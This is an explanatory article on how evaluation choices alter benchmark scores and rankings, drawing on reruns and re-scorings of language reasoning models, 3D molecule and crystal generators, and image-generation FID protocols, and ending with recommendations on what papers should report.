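The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, and the wording of its instructions can change scores a lot. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested four models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The models averaged 57.9% when told to think step by step but output only a letter. They averaged 89.3% when allowed to write a few short steps of reasoning and then the answer on its own line.

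Evaluators also choose whether to use a model's chat template, the special markers that its developers put around each message when training it to hold conversations. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that leaving the template out lowered the scores of models trained to follow instructions. Using the template can instead lower the scores of base models, which have only learned to continue text. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), two Qwen base models scored sharply lower with the official template.

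Including worked examples in a prompt, called few-shot prompting, can raise or lower a model's score. In Manik and Wang's tests, Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 79.4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, without examples and 68.1% with examples that showed step-by-step reasoning. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the same change raised its score from 61.8% to 68.1%.

The sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's choices are, also affects scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied it for nine models on small mathematics tests, and scores changed by up to 15 points. They also found that a low limit on output length lowered scores, since a model that reasons at length may run out of tokens before it states an answer.

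The number of attempts matters most when evaluators count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that solves a question 30% of the time has a 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. Papers call this score pass@5 and the success rate of a single attempt pass@1. Averaging pass@1 over 64 attempts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't raise it. Tools can also change what a test measures, because a model that can run code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself.

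### Three programs for one test

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA model had a much lower MMLU score there than in its paper. Analytics India Magazine reports that researcher Yao Fu reran the test and found that LLaMA scored higher than its rival Falcon. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to the evaluation code.

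Three programs for running MMLU were in use. All put five worked examples in the prompt, with small differences in wording, but they scored the answers differently.

- The original program, from the benchmark's creators, compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. The most probable letter counts as the answer, even if the model would rather have continued with some other word.
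- HELM, from Stanford, takes the token the model actually selects. If that token isn't the right letter, the answer is wrong.
- The Harness, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of whole answers, meaning the letter followed by the full text of the option. The leaderboard used this program.

Under the Harness's method, an option's score depends on its length and wording. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. The short option has a total probability of 0.5² = 0.25 and the long one 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, so the program picks the short one. If it instead averages the tokens' log probabilities, it picks the long one.

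Hugging Face ran all three programs on the same eight models.

| MMLU score (%) | HELM | Harness | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.1 | 37.7 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 35.0 | 25.4 |
| RedPajama-7B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 |

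Falcon-40B ranks first with the Harness and third with the other two programs. LLaMA-65B scores 14.9 points lower with the Harness than with HELM, while Falcon-40B scores only 4.4 points lower, so LLaMA-65B goes from leading Falcon-40B by 6.6 points to trailing it by 3.9. The weakest models score close to 25% with the original program, which is what guessing would give, but 33% to 35% with the Harness.

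The leaderboard had evaluated every model the same way, so its ranking was internally consistent. However, its scores weren't comparable with the one in LLaMA's paper, which came from an adapted version of the original program. Hugging Face didn't declare any of the three methods best, but noted that comparing only the four letters may help weak models too much by ruling out every other continuation. The Harness's developers changed their code to match the original program, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

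### The same answers, read by different programs

Many newer evaluations let the model write freely and then use a program called an answer extractor to find its answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much the extractor matters for models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and the training reinforces whatever produced correct answers. These models learn to put their final answer in a box, a formatting command common in mathematical writing.

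Lyu generated answers to 500 ARC-Challenge questions from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and its trained successor, then re-scored the same outputs with several extractors. When asked for an average speed, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." and its successor ended with a boxed B. Both are right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers marks the base model wrong.

| Where the extractor looks | Gain from training, in points |
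|---|---|
| Only in the box | 30.6 |
| In the box or in a stated answer (Lyu's own program) | 9.8 |
| In the box, then for any letter in the text | 1.0 |
| Only on a line that begins "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Lyu's own figure of 9.8 is still too high, because the program missed some of the base model's answers that the next extractor in the table found. Across four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, 82% of the gain measured with public extractors on multiple-choice questions disappeared under Lyu's extractor. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, only about 2% disappeared, because that base model already boxed its answers when asked to. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to tests they weren't written for, so the 82% doesn't estimate the error in any published gain.

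Extraction can also make a model seem much more sensitive to its prompt than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions with 12 differently worded prompts. They first scored four of the models on ARC-Challenge by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options. Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, and the models' rankings under different prompts had an average correlation of only 0.30. When another language model judged whether each written answer was correct, the correlation rose to 0.92.

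On MATH, a set of competition problems, the correlation was 0.96 with either method, because the benchmark's ordinary program already recognised equivalent mathematical expressions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using a model as judge raised the correlation for the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50.

A model can appear to reason poorly when the scoring program fails to extract its answers. Manik and Wang gave Phi-4-Reasoning 4.2% on GSM8K under their strict rules, but a more lenient search of the same outputs found the right answer 45.4% of the time. The strict program found no final answer in about 96% of cases. Manik and Wang limited outputs to 512 tokens, and the average response was about 2,000 characters long, which suggests that many were cut off.

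### One question is worth 3.3 points

The most contested scores of 2025 were on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has only 30 questions a year, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points.

Suppose a model always solves 5 of the questions, never solves 17, and solves the other 8 half of the time. Its average is 9 correct answers, or 30%. The standard deviation between runs is

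$$\sqrt{8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 1.4 \text{ questions} \approx 4.7 \text{ points}$$

This is close to what Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model that many groups used as a starting point. It averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The formula from the fifth section implies that two equally good models with that spread could differ by up to 13 points, or four questions, in 95% of single-run comparisons. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces this to about 4 points.

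The runs differ only in their sampling seed, so they don't show how much the scores would vary with randomness in training or with a different set of 30 exam questions. Randomness in training was the larger source of variation in the image models of the fifth section.

Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same result on another machine. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points. They also compared two evaluation programs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with both, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Each score was an average of three runs, so chance could explain the 4.5-point gap.

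### Which gains survived a rerun?

Before rerunning published reasoning models, Hochlehnert and colleagues listed how the original papers had tested them. The output limit ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, the temperature from 0 to 0.7, and the number of runs from 1 to 64. The team then retested the models with one program on one type of hardware, choosing the temperature separately for each model. They ran the smallest tests ten times and the rest three times.

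Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran some of the same models 32 times each in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The table shows three small models that other groups trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning.

| Score (%) | AIME 2024, published | AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues | AIME 2024, Tu and colleagues | AIME 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues |
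|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 | 24.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 30.3 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 | 24.0 |
| Starting model | not listed | 28.7 | not listed | 22.3 |

Open-RS3 ranked first of the three on the published scores and last in both reruns. Its gain over the starting model on AIME 2024 shrank to just 1.0 point. A lucky run is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The published score of 46.7% (14 correct answers) is 3.7 standard deviations above the average in Hochlehnert and colleagues' reruns, and they list the original score as an average of 32 runs. Some other difference in protocol probably contributed.

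DeepScaleR's published score was also too high, but when rerun, the model still beat its starting model by 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025. STILL-3 is harder to judge. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement, but the model gained 6.0 points on AIME 2024, more than differences between runs would normally produce. It gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025.

Gains often shrank on a newer test. LIMR, trained from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024 compared with the base model's 20.7%, but on AIME 2025 it scored 7.8% compared with 8.7%. Other improvements over base models were large and clear. On MATH-500, a 500-question selection from MATH, Oat-Zero-7B scored 79.4% and the same base model scored 64.3%, though the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions scored higher than both, at 82.9%.

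Models trained to imitate worked solutions from stronger models held up best in reruns. OpenThinker scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for its starting model, and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3%.

Reruns can raise scores as well as lower them. When Tu and colleagues reran the tests, AceReason-Nemotron-14B went from 78.6% to 77.3% on AIME 2024, and DAPO-Qwen-32B from 50.0% to 51.6%. Polaris-7B dropped by 6.1 points on AIME 2024 but rose by 4.6 on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition. They warn that some of these comparisons mix different ways of averaging attempts, so the differences measure sensitivity to the whole protocol.

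### Starting scores that were too low

A training method's gain is the difference between two scores, so a starting score that is too low inflates the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. In most of them, the starting model scored well below its official result or Hochlehnert and colleagues' result. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model did in a better evaluation. Chandak and colleagues suggest that prompt format, answer extraction, temperature and output limits caused the low starting scores.

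One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is correct. Training with correct rewards added 28.8 points. The paper reported a score of about 49% before training, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. With their baseline, the gain from random rewards would be about 6 points and the gain from correct rewards about 14.

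However, that subtraction mixes two protocols. A better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score, in which case the original gain could be real. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without rerunning anything, so they showed that the size of the gains is uncertain but could not determine the correct size. Lyu's re-scoring avoids this problem by applying each extractor to both models' outputs.

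*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, considers the cause of the gains from random rewards an open question. It reports that the gains were small or negative for Llama and OLMo2 models and largely vanished on AIME 2025. One proposed explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers attribute the gains to a detail of the training algorithm or to the strength of the starting model.

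Tu and colleagues' tests fit the first explanation. Given 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 58% of the MATH-500 answers right but none from AIME 2025. Standardising the prompt and extractor can't correct for memorised questions, so evaluators need questions newer than the model.

### Does the order hold for newer models?

Manik and Wang (2026) evaluated seven open models on four tests, using the same 238 questions per test for every model. For each of three prompt styles, they ranked the models by a weighted average of their test results. The order hardly changed between styles, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.96. Gemma-4-26B-A4B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B swapped first and second place, and two Qwen models also swapped places.

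The larger Gemma's narrow lead is less certain. With each model's best prompt, it scored 77.6% and the smaller Gemma scored 75.8%. When Manik and Wang drew 1,000 random sets of questions, the larger model with its best prompt came first in 926. But in a paired statistical test, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 21% of the time. These results are compatible because every draw came from the same pool of questions and used the same MATH questions. The smaller Gemma also leads if all four benchmarks count equally.

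A common protocol can also apply the same mistake to every model. In Manik and Wang's original version of TruthfulQA, the correct answer was always option A, and Phi-4-Reasoning scored 100%. After they shuffled the options and revised the prompt and answer extractor, the model scored 0.6%, while always choosing A would have scored 23.8%.

Other studies also found that large gaps between models persist across reruns but small ones don't. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) drew repeated samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions, and its models ranked in the same order every time. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, ranked 15 models on summarising legal texts with three different prompts. The strongest and weakest groups stayed apart, but models in the middle changed places, and Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged 0.68.

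*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) changed the questions instead of the prompt. When it kept half of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the overall order stayed close to the original, with a Kendall's tau of 0.92. But the order reversed in 47% of pairs of models from different families that had scored within one point of each other, close to the 50% expected by chance. The selection took account of which questions favor particular model families, so a random half would probably reverse fewer pairs.

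### What comparison tables disclose

When a laboratory compares a new model with its rivals, readers need to know the settings used for every score, whether the laboratory copied the scores or ran the rivals itself. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM, the group behind HELM, objected that developers had reported MMLU scores with non-standard prompting, which made them hard to compare. Its example was a Google blog post that compared Gemini Ultra's score with those of other models. The group responded by testing models with the same simple prompts and publishing every prompt and prediction.

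Some developers do describe their settings in detail. The DAPO paper reports its AIME score as an average over 32 attempts at a temperature of 1.0, and the AceReason paper reports an average over 64. The two scores are reasonably comparable despite the different numbers of attempts, because both estimate how often a single attempt succeeds. Counting only the best of 64 attempts would give a much higher score.

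The extractor, which reads a model's answer out of its generated text, can affect the score but is easier to overlook. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases of reasoning models, which contained 17 multiple-choice results from outside the models' main training subjects. Thirteen of these results came from extracting answers from generated text, and one came from comparing probabilities. The developers didn't say how they had computed the other three.

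## Do the same problems appear in molecule generation?

The scores of molecule generators depend on the protocol, as image scores do, but chemistry can sometimes show which protocol is wrong. These models propose chemical compounds, often as candidate drugs. Some write each molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, in which CCO stands for ethanol. Others place atoms in three-dimensional space, and many of these also predict which atoms are bonded. Related models generate crystals, whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern.

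Evaluators usually report several scores. *Molecular Sets (MOSES)*, a widely used benchmark, defines validity as the share of outputs that RDKit, a standard chemistry program, accepts as possible molecules. Uniqueness is the share of valid molecules left after removing repeats, and novelty is the share that don't appear in the training set. Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD) applies the FID formula to features from a network that predicts molecules' biological activity. As with FID, lower is better.

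RDKit may add hydrogen atoms or reinterpret bonds while reading a molecule, which can hide a generator's mistakes. Many papers on 3D molecules therefore also report stability, the share of molecules in which every atom has an allowed number of bonds.

### A carbon atom with three bonds

An atom's valency is its number of bonds, counting a double bond as two and a triple bond as three. A neutral carbon atom almost always has a valency of 4. Code that checks stability computes each atom's valency and looks it up in a table of values found in real molecules.

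Valency is harder to count in ring-shaped molecules such as benzene. Chemists can draw benzene's six ring bonds as alternating single and double bonds, but software often labels all six "aromatic" and counts each as 1.5. Each carbon has two ring bonds and a single bond to hydrogen, so its valency is 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.

*GEOM-drugs revisited* (Nikitin, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) found that the evaluation code for MiDi, an early 3D generator, counted each aromatic bond as 1. This gives a benzene carbon a valency of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The same code had apparently been used to build the table of allowed valencies, so the table listed 3 for neutral carbon. Benzene therefore passed the test, but so did an impossible carbon atom with only three single bonds. The evaluations of EQGAT-diff, SemlaFlow, Megalodon and FlowMol reused the code and had the same error. JODO's evaluation counted bonds differently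 but also relied on a faulty table.

Counting every aromatic bond as 1.5 doesn't fully solve the problem. A carbon atom shared between rings can have three aromatic bonds, which add up to 4.5, more than carbon's normal valence of 4. Nikitin and colleagues instead counted aromatic bonds separately from other bonds. For example, their table allows a neutral carbon to have three aromatic bonds and nothing else, or two aromatic bonds and one single bond.

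They scored 5,000 molecules from each of six models with three versions of the metric.

| Stable molecules (%) | Original code | Aromatic bonds counted as 1.5, old table | Corrected table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megalodon-flow | 99.0 | 63.2 | 98.7 |
| JODO | 98.1 | 51.7 | 96.3 |
| SemlaFlow | 98.0 | 60.8 | 96.9 |
| Megalodon-quick | 96.1 | 49.6 | 94.4 |
| FlowMol2 | 95.9 | 59.4 | 94.4 |
| EQGAT-diff | 93.5 | 45.1 | 89.9 |

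The full correction lowered the scores by 0.3 to 3.6 points and barely changed the order. JODO and SemlaFlow swapped places, but the gap between them is only 0.6 points and SemlaFlow's score has an uncertainty of 1.2. The incomplete correction in the middle column lowered scores by 36 to 48 points and moved FlowMol2 from fifth place to third.

Nikitin and colleagues also retrained the models on data that represented aromatic bonds as alternating single and double bonds. For five of the six models, the share of molecules that were valid and in one piece rose by 4 to 12 percentage points. SemlaFlow overtook Megalodon-flow on this measure, but the retrained Megalodon-flow was a smaller network than the original, so the new order doesn't show which method is better.

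### Running real molecules through the test

An older test of molecular stability infers bonds from the distances between atoms, using fixed thresholds. Only 2.8% of the molecules in GEOM-Drugs, the collection of drug-like molecules used to train these models, pass it. Real molecules should pass a test of chemical plausibility, so a test that most of them fail is flawed.

*Geometry-Complete Diffusion for 3D Molecule Generation and Optimization* (2023) reports that its model, GCDM, beat that 2.8% by 54%, and presents this as evidence that the model can generalise beyond the stable molecules in its training data. The test can't support that conclusion because it rejects 97% of the training data. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) still uses the older stability convention, although the 2.8% figure applies only to GEOM-Drugs.

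Energy tests can go wrong in a similar way. Evaluators "relax" a molecule by moving its atoms to the nearest arrangement with minimal energy, and the energy released shows how strained the original was. The molecules in GEOM-Drugs had already been relaxed with an approximate quantum calculation called GFN2-xTB, but some evaluators used a simpler formula, MMFF. Nikitin and colleagues found that GEOM-Drugs molecules release an average of 0.001 kcal/mol under GFN2-xTB and 16.4 kcal/mol under MMFF. A model that reproduced this training data perfectly would therefore appear to generate strained molecules when evaluated with MMFF.

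In this case the wrong test made the differences between models look smaller, but all six models kept the same order. JODO's molecules released 22% more energy than Megalodon-quick's under GFN2-xTB (7.0 against 5.8 kcal/mol), but only 2% more under MMFF.

However, the energy ranking is very different from the stability ranking. Megalodon-flow and SemlaFlow, the best two models on corrected stability, produced the most strained molecules, which released an average of 46.9 and 91.0 kcal/mol respectively. EQGAT-diff came last on stability, but its molecules released an average of only 11.1 kcal/mol. The stability test counts each atom's bonds without checking their lengths or angles, so a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. All three diffusion models beat all three flow models on energy, but the diffusion models used 500 sampling steps and the flow models used 100, which may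 explain part of the gap.

### Repairing molecules before scoring them

In *An evaluation of unconditional 3D molecular generation methods*, Buttenschoen, Ziv and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 molecules with each of five published models. They checked each molecule's bonds and geometry before and after a standard repair, in which software kept only the largest fragment, added missing hydrogen atoms and relaxed the structure.

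| Valid molecules (%) | As generated | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| SemlaFlow | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| FlowMol | 59.8 | 84.2 |
| EQGAT-diff | 59.7 | 84.2 |
| GeoLDM | 2.9 | 69.6 |
| GCDM | 0.2 | 95.2 |

GCDM rose from last place, at 0.2%, to first, at 95.2%, mostly because software added some hydrogen atoms that the model leaves out. Software can add these by standard rules, so the first score greatly understates how usable GCDM's molecules are. But the repair also fixes poor geometry, so the second score partly measures the relaxation software.

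GCDM's first place doesn't make it the best model overall. GEOM-Drugs itself scored 94.2% without repair, so the most valid set of molecules isn't necessarily the best one. GCDM also had the largest FCD from the training data, at 45.2, compared with 5.1 for SemlaFlow and EQGAT-diff, and its molecules covered a narrower range of structures. *Fixed-Dimensional Latent Flow for Generating Variable-Size 3D Molecules* (2026) applies the same repair procedure to 10,000 molecules from each of three models, but that procedure may still favour some models.

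### How many molecules are enough?

Özcelik and Grisoni (2025), in *How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery*, studied models that generate molecules as text. They trained three kinds of network on 1.5 million molecules, then trained them further on sets of 320 molecules known to act on a particular protein. They used five such sets for each of three proteins and generated a million molecules from every resulting model. Including tests of other sampling settings, they analysed about a billion molecules.

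As the number of generated molecules increased from 100 to a million, FCD kept falling until it levelled off above 10,000. Many studies use only 1,000 to 10,000. When models that had only been pretrained were compared with their much more varied training set, FCD needed more than a million molecules to level off. The cause is the finite-sample bias that also affects FID.

Özcelik and Grisoni measured the FCD between each training set and two groups of real molecules, one that acts on the same protein and one that doesn't. The active molecules should have been closer to the training set, but for two of the three proteins, the inactive ones were. Özcelik and Grisoni attribute this misleading result to sample size, since there were about nine times as many inactive molecules as active ones.

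Uniqueness also depends on sample size, and Özcelik and Grisoni found that it can rank models differently at different sizes. Suppose model A produces one molecule 5% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself, while model B picks evenly from a fixed list of 100,000 molecules. Model B would typically score higher in small samples, but model A would score higher in large ones because model B repeats itself more as the sample grows.

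| Molecules generated | Uniqueness of model A (invented) | Uniqueness of model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 100,000 | 95.0% | 63.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 95.0% | 10.0% |

Model B looks better in a sample of 1,000 molecules because it has produced few repeats, but its limited range becomes obvious at 100,000. Both results are correct, though only the larger sample shows how many different molecules each model can generate.

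Özcelik and Grisoni therefore treat uniqueness as a basic check for severe repetition. To measure variety, they prefer to count groups of structurally distinct molecules, a measure that ranked the models in the same order at every library size. Counting distinct chemical substructures gave almost the same results up to 85 times faster. They recommend comparing libraries of equal size, each with at least 100,000 molecules, and showing how the scores change with size.

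Not every metric needs that many molecules. Nikitin and colleagues found that validity and stability changed by at most 0.25 points when they scored 50,000 molecules instead of 5,000. Each of these scores is an average of yes-or-no results, so it doesn't have FCD's bias. MOSES suggests generating 30,000 molecules, which is ample for validity but may be too few for FCD.

### Twelve crystal generators under one protocol

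*LeMat-GenBench* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025) re-scored crystals from 12 models, all trained on the MP-20 collection. It used 2,500 crystals per model, except for one with only 1,000 available. The main score, S.U.N., is the share of crystals that are stable, unique and novel. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of known materials with the same overall composition has lower energy.

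Stability and novelty depend on which materials the evaluator treats as known. Betala and colleagues compared MP-20 with LeMat-Bulk, a much larger collection of about 5 million structures. They also measured stability before and after relaxing the crystals. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Share of crystals (%) | Stable, as generated | Stable, after relaxing | S.U.N. against MP-20 | S.U.N. against LeMat-Bulk |
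|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaID++ | 10.0 | 16.2 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| WyFormer-DFT | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| DiffCSP | 2.0 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| MatterGen | 1.3 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| ADiT | 0.1 | 17.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Crystal-GFN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The two stability columns use LeMat-Bulk and a single energy model, while the S.U.N. columns use the crystals as generated and the average of three energy models.

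Relaxing moved ADiT from tenth of the 12 models to first on stability, because its crystals were close to stable arrangements but not quite in them. The public leaderboard scores crystals as submitted, which favors models that produce finished structures. The relaxed scores are more useful to someone searching for new materials, who could relax the candidates first. But most of ADiT's stable crystals were already known, and its S.U.N. rate after relaxing was only 0.6%, compared with 1.3% for PLaID++.

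Replacing MP-20 with LeMat-Bulk as the collection of known materials took Crystal-GFN from second place on S.U.N. to a score of zero. All its valid crystals count as novel against either collection, so the drop comes entirely from stability. MP-20 lacks the competing materials needed to show that Crystal-GFN's crystals are unstable. A crystal that is missing from MP-20 but present in LeMat-Bulk isn't a discovery either, so the larger collection is the better guide to whether a model finds new materials.

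PLaID++ stayed first with both collections, though its developers trained it to do well on S.U.N. against MP-20. Its 0.9% is 22 crystals, and WyFormer-DFT is next with seven. No other model has more than four, so the order of the rest means little.

Betala and colleagues also found errors in common tests for crystals. SMACT, a program that checks whether a crystal's electric charges can balance, accepted only 82.7% of the structures they sampled from LeMat-Bulk. Their revised check accepted 94.3%, including many rare-earth compounds that SMACT had wrongly rejected.

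Another error comes from mixing two energy scales. Neural networks can estimate a crystal's energy quickly, but many evaluators compare these estimates with reference energies from a slower quantum calculation. Betala and colleagues tested this on crystals whose stability they already knew from the quantum calculation. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of stable crystals that a test identifies with the share of its "stable" labels that are correct. For a network called Orb-v3, F1 was 0.66 with mixed energies and 0.81 when the network also supplied the reference energies. As with mismatched resizing in FID, using the same method for both sets of values cancels much of the error.

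*Zatom-1* (2026), which introduces a newer generator of molecules and crystals, also evaluates 2,500 crystals and uses LeMat-Bulk to judge novelty. That makes its novelty scores easier to compare with the benchmark's, but evaluators still have to decide how different a crystal must be to count as new. *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling* (2025) compared seven generators and found that a measure based on symmetry ranked their novelty differently from one based on distances between atoms. Chemistry doesn't determine which ranking is right, because a crystal can have a familiar symmetry but unfamiliar distances between its atoms.

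## What should papers and benchmarks report?

Later evaluators can avoid many of the errors described so far if a paper states its full evaluation protocol. They can then match the protocol, or at least see that two scores used different protocols. The table lists what a paper on image generation needs to state.

| What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Metric package and version, feature network, resizing and file format | Switching between two versions of the Inception network changed one generator's FID by 1.61 |
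| Reference dataset, split, number of images and cropping | Comparing two models with different real photographs |
| Number of samples | Using 10,000 images instead of 50,000 adds about 3 points to an ImageNet FID |
| Balanced or random class labels | A gain of 0.07 to 0.20 that has nothing to do with the model |
| Guidance method, range searched, increment and the metric used to choose | A tuned model beating one at its default setting |
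| Sampler, number of steps and numerical precision | Rankings that hold only at one number of steps, or rounding errors like those in text diffusion models |
| Checkpoint rule and weight averaging | One model's best checkpoint competing with another's last |
| Training runs and sampling seeds, and whether the score is a mean or the best | The best of ten training runs gains nearly 2% |
| Tuning trials for every method, including baselines | Crediting a method with the benefits of a longer search |
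| Source of each score: copied, re-scored, re-sampled or retrained | Mixing protocols within one column |

A paper on language models should also report the prompt, chat template, output limit and the method used to extract answers. A paper on molecule generation should also report any repairs made to the molecules before scoring.

Most of these entries take only a line. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* reports that each main FID is the lowest of three, computed from the final checkpoint with different sampling seeds. It discloses one exception, a face model that scored slightly better at 480,000 steps than at the final 500,000. It also states that its ablations, which test changes to parts of the method, use the FID computed during training, so readers know not to compare those scores too closely with the main ones.

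Papers should report guidance in more detail, because Dufour and colleagues found that an error of 0.05 in the guidance factor affected FID about as much as generating a new set of images. They recommend that papers state how precisely they located the best factor. Their method, golden-section search, computes FID at two factors inside the range. If FID falls to a single minimum and then rises, the minimum can't lie beyond the worse of the two points, so the search discards that end of the range and repeats. They also advise tuning with the same kind of FID that the paper will report, whether guided or unguided.

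### What to rerun and what to release

Authors with 20 baselines don't need to rerun all of them. They should start with those whose scores are closest to their own model's, because a protocol mismatch worth 0.2 FID can't reverse a lead of 3 points. It helps to rerun a baseline twice, first with its original protocol and then with the common one. If the first run doesn't reproduce the published score, there is a problem with the rerun or the original description. If it does, the difference between the two runs is the effect of the new protocol on that baseline's score.

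Releasing a model's weights lets others generate new samples, while releasing its images lets them re-score the original ones. The images work with any metric, but 50,000 of them at 256 by 256 pixels take up about 9.8 gigabytes before compression. Their Inception features take up about 410 megabytes and are enough to recompute FID or KID with new reference photographs, but not to test another resizing function or feature network. The mean and covariance of those features take up only about 17 megabytes, but are enough only for FID. NeurIPS (2026) limits supplementary files to 100 megabytes, so only the mean and covariance would fit, and authors would have to link to the rest.

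One benefit of releasing outputs is that others can measure exactly how reporting conventions affect scores and rankings. *Rollout Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard for research on AI agents, regraded already public outputs under different reporting conventions. It could report exact score changes and ranking reversals without error bars because it generated no new outputs.

### A leaderboard with protocol columns

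The hypothetical leaderboard below ranks five ImageNet models. Every score uses 50,000 images, the same reference photographs and a guidance factor tuned for each model. Each model comes from one training run.

| Model (invented) | FID | Class labels | Inception weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.90 | Balanced | TensorFlow | New run |
| B | 1.94 | Balanced | TensorFlow | Re-sampled |
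| C | 2.02 | Random | TensorFlow | Copied |
| D | 2.10 | Random | PyTorch | Copied |
| E | 2.40 | Random | TensorFlow | Copied |

A careful reader who uses the last three columns can order only three of the ten pairs of models, although the models appear to rank from A to E without those columns.

C beats E by 0.38, or about 17%, under the same protocol. Both scores are copied, but this doesn't make the comparison unfair when the protocols match. A and B also beat E, although the labels differ. In the comparisons described earlier, balancing the labels lowered FID by at most 0.20, so E would probably score no better than 2.20, still well behind B.

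The 2% gap between A and B is too small to rank them, because chance alone can produce a gap of up to 3.6% between single training runs if these models vary as much as SiT did.

The other six pairs aren't comparable yet. With balanced labels, C would probably score between 1.82 and 1.95, so it could rank ahead of both A and B or behind both. D can't be compared with any other model, because nobody knows how much the PyTorch weights changed its score.

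Suppose someone re-scores D's saved images with the TensorFlow weights and gets 2.60, then re-samples C with balanced labels and gets 1.84. D drops from fourth place to last. C now beats B by 0.10 (5.3%), but leads A by only 0.06 (3.2%). Eight of the ten pairs can now be ordered without retraining any model.

Model C may clearly beat model B while model A scores too close to both to rank against either. A single column of ranks can't show this, so a leaderboard should also list which models each model clearly beats.

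The 3.6% threshold applies to one pair chosen in advance. If all five models were equally good, there would be about a 29% chance that at least one of the ten pairs differed by more than that. Raising the threshold to about 5.0% lowers that chance to 5%, and C's lead over B only just exceeds the higher threshold.

### Error bars for seeds, samples and rankings

Retraining a model with several seeds gives the most complete error bar of the three methods compared here, because it captures random variation in both training and sampling. If the standard deviation has to be estimated from the runs, the usual 95% interval extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean with three runs, but only 1.2 with five. The interval doesn't include errors that affect every run equally, such as sample-size bias or a badly tuned baseline.

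Dufour and colleagues offer a free online calculator that gives an error bar for any published FID. The calculator assumes that the model varies as much between runs as their SiT networks did.

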